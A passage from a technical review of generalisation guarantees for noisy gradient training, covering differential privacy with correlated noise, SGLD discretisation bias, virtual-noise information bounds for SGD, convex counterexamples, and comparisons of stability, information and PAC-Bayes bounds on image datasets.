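*Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (2026) does use whitening, but for a different purpose. It adds isotropic noise to the whitened gradients, then transforms them into a natural gradient instead of returning them to the original coordinates. The natural gradient takes shorter steps in directions where the model's predictions are more sensitive to the weights. The noise also shrinks in those directions, with covariance proportional to F⁻¹, where F is the Fisher information matrix, a measure of that sensitivity. Because the update has changed too, comparing this noise with the others by trace alone would be misleading.

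The covariance can leak information. Suppose one person's record is the only one whose gradient has a component in a certain direction. If training computes C from the raw gradients, there is noise in that direction only when the record is in the dataset, so the noise reveals that the record was included. Gilani and colleagues avoid this by estimating the mean and covariance only from the noisy gradients of earlier steps. The privacy calculation already treats those gradients as public, so processing them further causes no additional privacy loss.

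The estimate is less accurate as a result, and the method has to put upper and lower limits on the eigenvalues to keep it stable. A full covariance matrix for 1.6 million weights would have 2.56 trillion entries, so for large models Gilani and colleagues track only the leading k directions and clip and add noise within them. In their tests on tabular and image data, the method consistently beat earlier adaptive clipping methods at the same privacy level.

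### Noise that cancels over time

DP-SGD draws fresh noise at every step, so the variance of the accumulated noise grows in proportion to the number of steps. But noise in one step can partly cancel noise from earlier ones. As a simple example, let z(t) be independent Gaussian draws and add

z(t) − 0.9 z(t−1)

to the gradient at step t. Each step then takes back 90% of the previous draw, and after T steps the total is z(T) plus only a tenth of each earlier draw.

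An attacker who knows the rule can use later steps to estimate earlier noise, so the draws must be larger. If each record contributes to only one step, keeping the same privacy guarantee requires 5.3 times the variance of DP-SGD's noise. Even so, the total noise in the weights after 1,000 steps has about 58 times the variance of one DP-SGD draw, compared with 1,000 times for independent noise, so its standard deviation is about a quarter as large.

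The monograph *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) treats the general case, in which the noise at each step is a chosen combination of present and past draws. In *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning*, Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) prove that a good combination improves on DP-SGD. For linear regression, they derive precise bounds on the trained model's performance. The improvement depends on the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions with substantial curvature, and on the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures.

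The main practical drawback of correlated noise is memory use, since a training run typically has to store past noise vectors, each as large as the model. *DP-λCGD* (2026) cites a result that storing four such vectors is enough to improve on DP-SGD, and proposes a method that needs essentially no more memory than DP-SGD. Gilani and colleagues point out that nobody had yet studied correlated noise with adaptive clipping.

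Correlated noise can also improve a generalisation guarantee. The expected generalisation gap is at most √(ρ/2) for any method with privacy loss ρ, so correlated noise gives the same bound with less harm to training. Harel and colleagues' bound does not apply directly, because it requires each step to depend only on the current weights and fresh randomness.

### What the step size changes

In bounds that add up a term for each step, a full-gradient step contributes βη‖Δ‖²/4, so halving the step size η and doubling the number of steps leaves the total unchanged. Smaller steps help only where a theorem requires them, as the minibatch stability bounds with faster rates do. These bounds apply directly to the discrete steps, so they contain no discretisation error.

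Bounds that rely on the Gibbs posterior are more sensitive. With finite steps, SGLD settles into a slightly different distribution, and the difference is called the discretisation bias. Paulin and Whalley (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, bound it for training objectives whose curvature lies between μ > 0 and s in every direction. They measure it by the Wasserstein distance W, here the smallest root-mean-square distance between paired draws. In the notation used here, their result for small enough steps is

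√(βμ) × W ≤ 12ηs√d + min(ηβq²/2, √(2ηβ) × r)

Here r² is the average squared length of the error in the minibatch gradient, and q⁴ is the average fourth power of that length. The first term is the bias that remains with full gradients. The second term comes from using minibatches and is proportional to η if q is finite, and to √η otherwise.

With β = 50,000, μ = 0.02, s = 1, 1.6 million weights and a minibatch error of length 0.1, the bound on W is 4.9 at η = 0.01. If the loss can change by 1 per unit of distance, this bound gives no information about a loss between 0 and 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 requires a step size of about 0.00002, which means five million steps if the step sizes sum to 100. Nearly all of the bound comes from the first term, so larger minibatches would hardly reduce it.

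The minibatch term depends on more than the variance of the gradient error because Gaussian noise can mask many small errors but not a few huge ones. Paulin and Whalley illustrate this with a one-dimensional Gaussian target and a gradient error that is almost always zero but very occasionally enormous. At a step size of 0.01 and an error variance of 4, these spikes can shift the stationary distribution by up to 0.14 from the one obtained with exact gradients, while Gaussian errors of the same variance shift it by only 0.01. In a real dataset, a few examples with very long gradients could produce similar spikes. Clipping would remove them, but it generally biases the gradient estimate, and the theorem requires an unbiased one.

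The known bounds are even weaker for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Maurer and colleagues calculated how small the step size η must be for their area bound to be rigorous. Existing theory bounds the KL divergence between the long-run distribution and the Gibbs posterior by about 8ηd, where d is the number of weights, if its unknown constants are optimistically set to 1. This value must be smaller than the average training loss, which is at most 1, to distinguish the Gibbs posterior at β from the one at 2β. Their smallest network has 392,500 weights, so η must be of the order of 10⁻⁷. At that step size, it takes about a billion steps for the step sizes to add up to 100.

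### Choosing the temperature

The bound of Harel and colleagues is of order √(β/n), so it is useful only if the inverse temperature β is at most of order n. They note that earlier bounds for Langevin dynamics also need noise at least this strong. Lowering β tightens the bound on the generalisation gap but raises the training loss.

Near a minimum, SGLD has tr(Σ) = 2ηd/β, so the noise raises the training loss by roughly tr(Σ)/(4η) = d/(2β), provided that all d directions are curved enough to settle. In a linear regression problem, Harel and colleagues found that noise does little harm and the bound is still useful when β is much larger than d and much smaller than n. For a network with 1.6 million weights and β = 50,000, d/(2β) gives an excess loss of 16. A ten-class network that guesses at random has a loss of only 2.3, so for such a network to train at this temperature, most of its directions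 must be too flat to count towards d.

Suppose that k directions count, the loss lies between 0 and 1 with an initial value of 1, and n = 50,000. Ignoring the small confidence term, noise then contributes k/(2β) to the training loss and √(β/(2n)) to the bound on the gap. The table shows the β that minimises their sum:

| Directions that count (k) | Best β | Added training loss | Bound on the gap | Sum |
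|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 4,600 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 22,000 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

In each case, the best β is well below n, the value that gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. It grows only like the cube root of n, so the gap widens as n increases.

Neural networks can learn easy data despite strong noise. Maurer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on n = 8,000 MNIST digits in two classes. The training error fell from 50% to 17% at β = 500 and to 10% at β = 1,000, an eighth of n. With random labels, the training error fell to about 10% only at far lower temperatures, around β = 64,000. On a few small two-class datasets, Harel and colleagues found values of β of order n at which the training error and the bound on the generalisation gap summed to less than 0.5, the error rate of guessing.

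For bounds that add up the divergence from each step, the temperature can change during training. The square-root rule applies over time as well as across directions. For a fixed total amount of noise and equal step sizes, the best variance at each step is proportional to the typical length of the gradient difference. Suppose this length is 1 for the first tenth of training and 0.1 afterwards. The rule then gives the early noise ten times the variance of the later noise, and the total divergence is a third of what constant noise would give. The schedule must not depend on the training data, and Harel and colleagues' bound does not apply if the temperature changes.

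Stronger noise can shrink the gap between training and test error while making predictions worse. For example, if a run with weak noise has a training error of 0% and a test error of 20%, and stronger noise changes these to 22% and 23%, the gap falls from 20 points to 1 but the test error rises by 3 points. Harel and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't imply that more noise lowers the test error. They still see a possible benefit on data that nobody could learn, such as random labels, because noise keeps the training error high and so prevents a good fit from misleading the user. In their small experiments, a little noise reduced the gap without much harm to the test error.

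## Do the guarantees carry over to SGD without added noise?

Most developers train with plain SGD or a close variant, without injected noise. Uniform stability bounds apply to such runs, but they are useful only for convex losses or very small steps. Bounds based on KL divergence become infinite as the noise goes to zero.

One can still apply the KL arguments to plain SGD by adding noise in the proof but not in training, or by treating minibatch randomness as if it were Gaussian noise. Both approaches give bounds that depend on features of ordinary training, such as the spread of the gradients and the flatness of the final minimum. This is the main reason to think that noise-based theory is relevant to plain SGD. The main reason for doubt is that gradient methods provably generalise on some convex problems where information bounds fail to show it.

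### Noise that exists only in the proof

Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, leave the training run alone and define a second, virtual path U(t) that starts from the same weights:

U(t+1) = U(t) − η g(W(t)) + ε(t)

Here ε(t) is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every coordinate. The update uses the gradient at the real weights W(t), so the noise never affects training. After T steps, U(T) equals W(T) plus accumulated noise ξ with variance Tσ² per coordinate.

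The argument of Pensia and colleagues limits the information that U(T) carries about the training sample, and therefore its generalisation gap. Getting back to the real weights costs an extra term, the difference between the gaps of U(T) and W(T). For a constant step size and a sub-Gaussian loss with constant R, the result is

expected gap ≤ √((4R²/n) × sum over t of (η²/σ²) × (V(t) + Γ(t))) + F

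- V(t) is the gradient variance, the average squared distance between the minibatch gradient and the gradient of the expected loss at the same weights.
- Γ(t) is the gradient sensitivity, the average squared change in the gradient of the expected loss when one adds the noise accumulated so far to the weights.
- F is the final-loss sensitivity. Adding ξ to the final weights changes both the expected loss and the training loss, and F is the average difference between these two changes, in absolute value.

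Γ appears because the proof compares two virtual paths at the same point. Different noise may have brought them there, so their real weights can differ, and the gradients can then differ even if the data have no effect on them.

The bound holds for every σ fixed independently of the data, so one can use the best value without tuning anything in training. For SGLD with the same noise, Neu and colleagues prove a similar bound without Γ and F. There the noise disturbs the actual run, so the harm it does appears in the training loss rather than in those two terms.

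Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) use an extreme case in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* to show why F needs care. If σ is enormous, the virtual weights are almost pure noise and carry almost no information about the data. Their training loss and expected loss are then nearly equal, so F is essentially the generalisation gap of the real weights, and the bound only limits that gap by itself. A useful guarantee therefore needs a separate bound on F, usually obtained by showing that noise barely changes the loss.

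### Flat minima and the best virtual variance

Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, remove Γ by measuring V(t) relative to the average gradient over all runs at each step, instead of the expected gradient at the current weights. This usually increases V(t), but Γ grows as virtual noise accumulates, and removing it made the sum over steps much smaller in their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

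Their version also makes it easy to find the best σ. Let A be the sum of η²V(t) over all steps, and let h be the trace of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the final weights, which adds up the curvature in all directions. To second order, the accumulated noise raises the loss by Tσ²h/2. If noise does not lower the expected loss on average, the bound becomes

expected gap ≤ √(R²A/(nσ²)) + Tσ²h/2

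More noise shrinks the information term and increases the flatness term. The sum is smallest when the information term is twice the flatness term, which gives

expected gap ≤ 1.5 × (R²ATh/n)^(1/3)

A flatter minimum allows more virtual noise and a smaller bound. The table uses the running example (n = 50,000, η = 0.01, 10,000 steps, a loss between 0 and 1) with batches of 100, and assumes V(t) = 0.01 throughout.

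| Total curvature h | Best accumulated noise per weight | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.19 |

In a network with 1.6 million weights, h = 1 means that the loss is almost perfectly flat in nearly every direction. The best noise is also nine times the standard deviation of the starting weights in the earlier PAC-Bayes example, which was about 0.03. Noise that large probably takes the network far outside the region where a second-order approximation holds.

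The rates are slow too. For smooth losses and a fixed number of weights, Neu and colleagues' bound does not shrink to zero as the number of training examples n grows if SGD makes one pass with small batches and the classic step size of order 1/√n. The bound shrinks as n^(−1/3) with a step size of order 1/n, and as 1/√n with about √n steps on batches of about √n examples.

These formulas give tighter bounds for large batches because averaging more gradients reduces V(t). In practice, large batches often generalise worse, supposedly because they lead to sharper minima. The bound takes the final minimum as given, and Neu and colleagues say that their analysis does not explain why SGD would end up in a flat one. In experiments, Wang and Mao found that a larger step size moved the information and flatness terms in opposite directions, so a user cannot choose a step size from the formula alone.

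It did, however, lead Wang and Mao to propose a training method that averages the training loss over small Gaussian perturbations of the weights, which penalises sharp minima. They found it competitive with the best regularisers of the time. They also observed that the gradient variance fell early in training and rose again around when the network began to memorise. Clipping the gradients from then on reduced the memorisation.

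### Other kinds of virtual noise

Much of the flatness term comes from noise that accumulates over thousands of steps. In *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*, Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025) therefore perturb only the current weights, so the final virtual weights contain a single draw of noise. For bounded losses, they state an information term of order 1/n and, with the best noise variance, a total bound of order n^(−2/3).

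A simple example casts doubt on this improvement. Suppose the data determine a sign, and each of 10,000 steps moves one weight by η in that direction. The weight ends 10,000η from its start. If the only noise is a final draw with standard deviation 1,000η, the final weight reveals the sign, which carries 0.69 nats. But adding up the steps, each with a signal a thousandth the size of the noise, gives only 0.005 nats. That sum is correct for Neu and colleagues' virtual path, where the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 100,000η and hides the sign. With one final draw, the information can grow with the square of the number of steps, so a sum over steps can underestimate it.

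The square-root covariance result suggests shaping the noise to the gradients or curvature seen during training. Neu and colleagues allow any covariance fixed in advance. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, Partohaghighi lets the covariance at each step depend on the earlier weights, batches and gradients. The reference path in the proof also needs a covariance, which cannot be computed from data that the path must not depend on. If the two covariances differ, the bound includes an extra KL divergence term for the mismatch.

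This penalty can be very large in high dimensions. If the actual variance is 1% above the reference variance in each of 1.6 million directions, each step adds about 40 nats. After 10,000 steps the total is 400,000 nats, while a bound for 50,000 examples is already vacuous at 100,000 nats. The penalty disappears if both paths can use the same covariance, computed for example from public data or from the part of the virtual path that is also available to the reference.

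*Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) adds an intermediate path between the real path and the noisy one. This "omniscient" path may depend on the whole training run, including the data, so the proof can shift the final weights to a more favourable point before adding noise. The bound then includes a flatness term and a penalty for the shift.

### Why minibatch noise is not a substitute

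SGD's minibatch sampling already introduces randomness, which could replace the virtual noise in the analysis. Wang and Mao (2022), in *Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens*, follow earlier work in modelling SGD as full-gradient descent plus Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the minibatch noise. For small steps, this model approximates a stochastic differential equation, a continuous process driven by random noise. They trained two standard image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, with both SGD and the Gaussian model on three datasets, using ten random seeds each. The two methods performed almost identically, and their gradient norms and curvature changed in similar ways during training.

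For the Gaussian model they prove

expected gap ≤ √((R²/n) × sum over steps and directions of the average of log(a/â))

where a is the variance of single-example gradients in a direction over all possible data, and â is the variance over the training sample. The step size cancels because it multiplies both the gradient and the noise. The bound is small if the training gradients vary as much as gradients on new data would. But even if â is only 1% below a in each of 1.6 million directions, the bound is vacuous after 13 steps for n = 50,000 and a loss between 0 and 1.

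In a large network the formula is not finite. The gradients of n examples vary in at most n − 1 directions, so with 50,000 examples and 1.6 million weights, at least 1.55 million directions have no minibatch noise. Wang and Mao have to assume that the noise covers every direction, and they list this as a limitation. They suggest working in a smaller subspace where training takes place. That would work for a subspace fixed in advance, but replacing an example changes the span of the training gradients, and two Gaussians on different subspaces have infinite KL divergence.

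Real minibatch noise is also discrete, which by itself makes the KL divergence infinite between runs on a dataset and on a copy with one example replaced. Switching to a measure that stays finite does not solve the problem. With one example per batch, the probabilities of any event after one step differ by at most 1/n between the two runs. But a full pass always uses the replaced example, so by the end of it the two runs may have no possible final weights in common.

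The minibatch noise can also vanish when it would be most useful. At weights where every training example has zero gradient, every batch gradient is also zero, and SGD stops moving the weights. Injected noise does not depend on the data in this way, so it would still move them.

Researchers disagree about whether a Gaussian is the right model for SGD's noise. Some argue that the noise has much heavier tails. Others reply that the evidence for this wrongly assumed the same noise distribution in every direction, and that Gaussian noise reproduces SGD's test performance well. Similar performance would not be enough to extend the proofs to SGD, because the theory behind the Gaussian model shows only that the distributions of SGD and the model are close in a weak sense. Two processes can have nearly the same average loss even if only one has finite mutual information with the data.

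Wang and Mao also derive bounds from the end of training, where they approximate the loss by a quadratic bowl. If the curvature matches the gradient covariance and the step size is small, the weights settle into a Gaussian around the minimum with variance η/(2b) per coordinate, where b is the batch size. Let δ be the distance the minimum moves when one removes a training example. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a fixed δ, the gap is then at most

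δ√(b/(2η))

For b = 100 and η = 0.01, the bound is 71δ, so keeping it to 0.1 requires the minimum to move by no more than 0.0014. The bound involves no sum over steps, and it shrinks as 1/n if δ does. But the noise must again have variance in every direction, and a deep network retrained without one example may reach a quite different minimum.

### Convex problems where information bounds fail

Convex losses are a clear test for information bounds, because we already know from stability arguments how well gradient methods generalise on them. If gradients have length at most 1 and the weights stay in a ball of radius 1, suitably tuned gradient descent on n training examples has a generalisation gap of order 1/√n, regardless of the number of weights. Haghifam and colleagues asked whether this result also follows from information bounds.

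The simpler of their two counterexamples is a linear problem with 2n² weights. Each example corresponds to one randomly chosen weight, and its loss is minus the value of that weight. Gradient descent from zero raises exactly the weights that correspond to training examples, so the final weights reveal which examples were in the training set. The conditional mutual information is close to its maximum, and the bound is about 2.4. With n = 50,000, the true generalisation gap is only about 0.0045. Bounds based on one example at a time, or on the losses alone rather than the weights, fail in the same way.

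Gaussian noise would help in this example. Weights of zero have a loss of 0, and the trained weights have a training loss of only −0.0045, so noise could completely obscure the trained weights while barely raising the training loss. To show that virtual noise can also fail, Haghifam and colleagues need a problem in which noise raises the loss substantially.

In their main construction, each example z is a list of d fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and the loss is

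sum over i of z(i)w(i)² + λ⟨w, z⟩ + max(0, largest weight)

with a tiny constant λ. Take n = 20 training examples for illustration, although the theorem concerns large n. The construction then has about 629 million weights and uses 800 steps of size 0.005. In about 600 coordinates, all twenty examples happen to have a 0. Haghifam and colleagues call these the bad coordinates.

The λ term pushes all other weights slightly below zero, which leaves the bad ones as the largest. At each step, the last term of the loss then lowers one bad weight by 0.005. It stays there because the terms that contain z(i) are zero for every training example. At the end, the bad weights are at −0.005 and all the others are much closer to zero, so the trained model reveals which coordinates are bad.

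That list identifies the training set, because every training example has a 0 in all 600 bad coordinates and a fresh example does with probability 2^(−600). Hiding the list would require noise of about 0.005 in each weight. Across 629 million weights, such noise has a length of about 125, which puts the weights far outside the ball of radius 1. Projecting them back into the ball leaves an expected loss about 0.5 too high. Noise that raises the loss by at most 0.05 has a standard deviation of about 0.000013 per weight, which is about 400 times too small to hide the list.

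Haghifam and colleagues prove that for large n, no noise level makes both the information term and the change in loss small, even if it is chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution. At least one of the two stays above a fixed constant, while the true generalisation gap shrinks as 1/√n. The same construction is also a counterexample for PAC-Bayes bounds that use the average posterior as the prior.

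Because of this result, adding isotropic Gaussian noise to the final weights, bounding the information and then bounding the change in loss cannot give a general proof that gradient descent generalises on such convex problems. The method could still work on a given neural network, since the construction needs exponentially many weights (for n = 50,000, the number of weights has more than 15,000 digits) and a loss with a kink. Haghifam and colleagues leave open whether virtual noise also fails for smooth or strongly convex losses, or in lower dimensions, and whether another comparison algorithm, such as sampling from the Gibbs posterior, would succeed.

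### Must every accurate learner carry so much information?

*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) proves that, in general, using a different algorithm cannot avoid leaving such a trace. The proof uses a simple loss, ‖w − z‖². Each of the d coordinates of z is +1/√d or −1/√d, with an unknown bias, and the best weights are the mean of z.

The proof uses techniques from attacks on private algorithms. Any estimate of a coordinate's bias that beats a trivial guess must correlate with the training examples in that coordinate, and this correlation implies a minimum amount of information about them. These amounts add up over the coordinates. For some choice of biases, a learner whose expected loss is within ε of the best possible must therefore retain information of order at least d/(ε⁵n⁶), up to logarithmic factors. For fixed n and ε, this bound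 grows without limit as d increases. The theorem also covers noisy algorithms, so adding enough noise to remove the information would make the learner too inaccurate.

Livni sees no contradiction with the SGLD bounds that do not include the number of weights. Those bounds include the noise level instead, and in high dimensions, adding enough noise to make them useful also makes the training loss large.

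The constant in the theorem is tiny, but one can do the calculation directly for a specific learner. This learner outputs the average of 50,000 training examples plus Gaussian noise that raises the expected loss by 0.01. With 1.6 million unbiased coordinates, the output carries about 1,600 nats of information about the training examples. The loss lies between 0 and 4, so R = 2 and the basic information bound on the generalisation gap is 0.51, while the true gap is 0.00004.

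The bound can be tightened for this particular problem. The value R = 2 uses only the range of the loss. For any fixed weights in the unit ball, the loss is a sum of many small independent contributions, so it varies very little between examples and is sub-Gaussian with R = 2/√d. With this value, the dimension cancels and the bound falls to 0.0004. The failure is therefore partly due to the crude limit on the loss, not only to the amount of information.

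Livni asked whether conditional mutual information could give better generalisation bounds, since it can never exceed n log 2. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) showed in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that it cannot in the worst case. A learner within ε of the best loss must have conditional mutual information of order at least 1/ε², or 1/ε if the loss is strongly convex. The smallest achievable ε is of order 1/√n in general and 1/n under strong convexity, so the conditional mutual information is of order n in both cases and the generalisation bound does not shrink as the sample grows.

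These lower bounds apply to information in the full list of weights. Sefidgaran and colleagues first project the weights onto a few random directions, and their method gives a bound of order 1/√n on Livni's problem as well. It works there because the part of the loss that affects the gap is linear in the weights, and a random projection roughly preserves a linear function. The loss of a deep network does not have this linear structure.

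## How the guarantees compare on one training run and on real networks

The four approaches build on the same term for each noisy step, but they differ in their assumptions and in what a user must know to compute a bound. In the table, τ is the total step size, and the rates in n hold for fixed β and τ.

| | Stability | Information | PAC-Bayes | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | Bounded loss; gradients of length at most L, or noise that is strong relative to gradient differences | Sub-Gaussian loss | Loss between 0 and 1; prior fixed in advance | Every example's gradient clipped |
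| Rate in n | 1/n, or 1/√n for minibatches with weak noise | 1/√n, or 1/n for full gradients with a data-dependent prior | 1/√n, or 1/n at zero training error | 1/n |
| Training time | Grows like √τ | Grows like √τ | No growth if regularisation matches the initialisation | Grows like √τ; levels off for convex losses |
| Gradients | L, or measured differences between examples | L, or measured prediction errors | None, or measured lengths | The chosen clipping length |
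| Inverse temperature | √β | √β | √β, or β at zero training error | √β |
| Type of guarantee | On average; with high probability at the cost of a term of order 1/√n | Mostly on average | With high probability over samples | On average or with high probability |
| Computable from training data | Before training if L is known; otherwise by resampling | Estimates from repeated runs | Yes, from the initial loss before training | Yes, before training |

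### One run, three formulas

The figures in this example come from putting one set of numbers into three formulas from earlier sections: the full-gradient stability bound, the mutual-information bound of Pensia and colleagues, and the PAC-Bayes bound of Harel and colleagues. None of the figures are taken from a paper.

The idealised run takes full-gradient steps on n = 60,000 examples with β = 6,000. A total step size of 10 corresponds to 1,000 steps of size 0.01. The guarantee applies to the error rate, while training minimises a cross-entropy loss that starts at ln 2 = 0.693. Weight decay matches the initialisation, and the PAC-Bayes bound may fail with probability δ = 0.05.

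| Longest gradient L | Total step size | Stability | Mutual information | PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.003 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.29 | 35 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 3.5 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 350 | 0.19 |

The stability bound is about 120 times smaller than the mutual-information bound in every row, because it includes only one example's share of the gradient. The PAC-Bayes bound contains neither L nor τ, and it becomes the smallest of the three once L²τ exceeds 0.693n, or about 41,600. This threshold doesn't depend on the inverse temperature β, because the stability and PAC-Bayes bounds both grow like √β. Reaching it takes about four million steps with L = 1 and about 400 with L = 100.

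In continuous-time gradient descent without noise, the squared length of the full gradient, summed over time, equals the fall in the training loss. This helps explain why the PAC-Bayes bound can ignore gradient lengths. Since the loss starts at 0.693 and cannot become negative, the gradient could keep a length of 1 only until the step sizes added up to 0.693. Noise raises the loss again, so a noisy run can have long gradients for much longer, but many of those gradients only undo the effect of the noise. They all add to the mutual-information bound, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound depends only on the net fall in the loss.

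The stability and mutual information bounds limit the generalisation gap averaged over training sets, while the PAC-Bayes bound holds for at least 95% of training sets. This stricter guarantee barely loosens the bound here, since ln(1/δ) is 3 nats and β times the initial loss is 4,158. If the run reached zero training error, the sharper PAC-Bayes theorem would lower the bound from 0.19 to 0.07.

The PAC-Bayes bound strictly covers only continuous Langevin dynamics. This run takes discrete steps, and the stationary distribution of the discrete process has no known formula. Harel and colleagues cite Azizian and colleagues, who found that the long-run distribution of SGD resembles a Gibbs posterior but also depends on the step size and the geometry of the loss.

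The stability bound is this small only with full gradients. With batches of 100 and the same noise, the simple minibatch argument gives a bound of 0.07 for L = 1 and 7 for L = 100 at a total step size of 10. Mou and colleagues' faster minibatch rate does not apply here, because with opposite gradients of length 1 it requires ηβL′² to be at most 0.69, and here ηβL′² is 240.

If training clips gradients to length L, the run is also differentially private. For a total step size of 10 and δ = 0.00001, ε is 0.03 for L = 1 and 2.9 for L = 100. In the last row of the table, ε is 44. The generalisation bound from the privacy loss is the same as the stability bound in each case.

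Harel and colleagues also compare their result with three earlier bounds that stay finite no matter how long Langevin training runs. The bound by Mou and colleagues requires measuring gradients. The bound by Li and colleagues contains the factor exp(4βM), and the one by Futami and Fujisawa contains exp(8βM), where M is an upper bound on the loss. With M = 0.693 and β = 6,000, the exponents are about 16,600 and 33,300.

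### Bounds from measured gradients

L is unknown for real networks, so most experiments measure gradients during training. A useful bound should be small for a network trained on true labels and, to be correct, large for one that has memorised random labels. The noise it requires should also leave the network reasonably accurate.

Negrea and colleagues trained four networks with SGLD. Their noise starts very strong, with β = 10, and weakens exponentially until β reaches a ceiling.

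| Dataset and network | Final β | Passes over the data | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2,000 | 15 | 1.40% | 4.12% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 55,000 | 15 | 1.81% | 2.03% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 55,000 | 25 | 8.3% | 10.83% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 55,000 | 50 | 6.9% | 29.9% |

Squared incoherences were 100 to 10,000 times smaller than squared gradient lengths. The bound contains the square root of the sum of squared incoherences, so it is 10 to 100 times smaller than a bound of the same form that uses gradient lengths instead.

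On MNIST, the estimated bound stayed below 1 for many more passes than that of Mou and colleagues. Negrea and colleagues plot these values rather than listing them. The theorem averages over training samples and runs, and the simulation estimated that average from ten outer repetitions with ten inner ones each.

The temperature schedule probably helps the bound. Each step's contribution to the bound is proportional to the inverse temperature β, which is lowest at the start, when the noise is strongest and gradients are usually largest. On MNIST, the convolutional network reaches its final temperature after about 860 steps, or 1.6 passes through the data.

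A hotter schedule tightened the bound, and the gap between training and test error on MNIST after five passes was 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a colder schedule. But the hotter run had the higher test error, because its training error was 5.18% instead of 3.21%. A smaller step size also tightened the bound, but the gap after six passes was 1.1 points, compared with 1.0 for the larger step size. Negrea and colleagues warn that low training error is hard to reach with small steps and strong noise.

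All these runs used true labels, so they do not test how memorisation affects the bound. Accuracy was reasonable on MNIST but weak on CIFAR-10, where the small AlexNet of Zhang and colleagues had a test error of about 24% without added noise. Negrea and colleagues did not aim for the best accuracy and expected further tuning to improve it.

Banerjee and colleagues trained convolutional networks on the same three datasets. Adding their bound to the training error gave a much tighter limit on the test error than the bounds of Li and colleagues, Negrea and colleagues, and Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues did.

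The bound from Banerjee and colleagues is smaller than the two information bounds because it shrinks like 1/n, while the others shrink like 1/√n. On MNIST, it was smaller even though its gradient term, the squared gradient discrepancy, was one to two orders of magnitude larger than the squared incoherence. On CIFAR-10, the two gradient terms differed by less.

They also trained on a subset of MNIST with increasing shares of random labels. As the training error went to zero, the bound rose with the share of random labels, which is the behaviour one wants. The theorem's noise condition makes this result hard to interpret, though. Banerjee and colleagues show that any run of T steps that meets this condition has a bound of order √T/n. For a loss between 0 and 1 the constant is 1.58, so

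expected gap ≤ 1.58√T/n

This holds for any labels. A network that memorises random labels in ten classes has a gap of 0.9, so by this formula it needs at least 32 million steps if n = 10,000, and more than 300,000 if n = 1,000. A run that memorises the labels sooner must have used weaker noise than the theorem allows. So unless the random-label runs were extremely long, their bounds are estimates that the proof does not cover.

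The condition also affects accuracy. In the earlier example with a step size of 0.01 and opposite gradients of length 1, it required β ≤ 6. Smaller gradient differences allow weaker noise, so the effect on accuracy depends on how similar the examples' gradients are during training.

In the two earlier experiments with overfitted networks, the 2020 bound of Haghifam and colleagues stayed below 1, while the variance bound of Wang, Gao and colleagues was vacuous but rose with the share of wrong labels.

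### A bound known before training

The bound of Harel and colleagues depends only on β, n, δ and the initial loss, so a user can calculate it before training. They tested it on two-class versions of several datasets, using networks with four hidden layers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and five convolutional layers for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street.

The limit on the true error in the table is the training error plus the bound. The last column, which is not in their paper, comes from putting the same limit on the KL divergence into the sharper PAC-Bayes theorem. All bounds use δ = 0.01.

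| Dataset | β/n | Training error | Test error | Limit from the simple bound | Limit from the sharper theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.03 | 10.7% | 11.6% | 21% | 18% |
| MNIST | 0.15 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 28% | 22% |
| MNIST | 1 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 62% | 56% |
| MNIST | no noise | 0.01% | 2.3% | – | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.03 | 10.0% | 10.9% | 22% | 18% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 7.7% | 8.0% | 34% | 29% |
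| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 5.3% | 6.8% | 73% | 69% |
| Fashion-MNIST | no noise | 2.5% | 6.8% | – | – |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 7.5% | 10.3% | 13% | 11% |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 4.4% | 6.7% | 15% | 10% |
| SVHN | 0.15 | 2.5% | 4.5% | 25% | 17% |
| SVHN | 1 | 1.2% | 3.4% | 60% | 53% |

The limits are close to the test error when the noise is strong. On SVHN at β = 0.01n, the sharper theorem gives a limit of 11.0%, compared with a test error of 10.3% and an error of 50% from guessing. The theorem covers continuous dynamics, but these runs used SGLD with a step size of 0.01, so the limits are not strictly proved for the trained networks.

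At β = n, the noise barely reduces accuracy. The test error on MNIST was 2.8%, compared with 2.3% without noise, and on Fashion-MNIST there was no difference. But at this temperature the limits exceed 50%, which is useless for two classes. The tightest limits come with a clear loss of accuracy. On MNIST, the test error at β = 0.03n was five times as high as without noise. The increase was smaller on SVHN, where β = 0.03n gave a limit of 10% and a test error about twice the lowest in the table.

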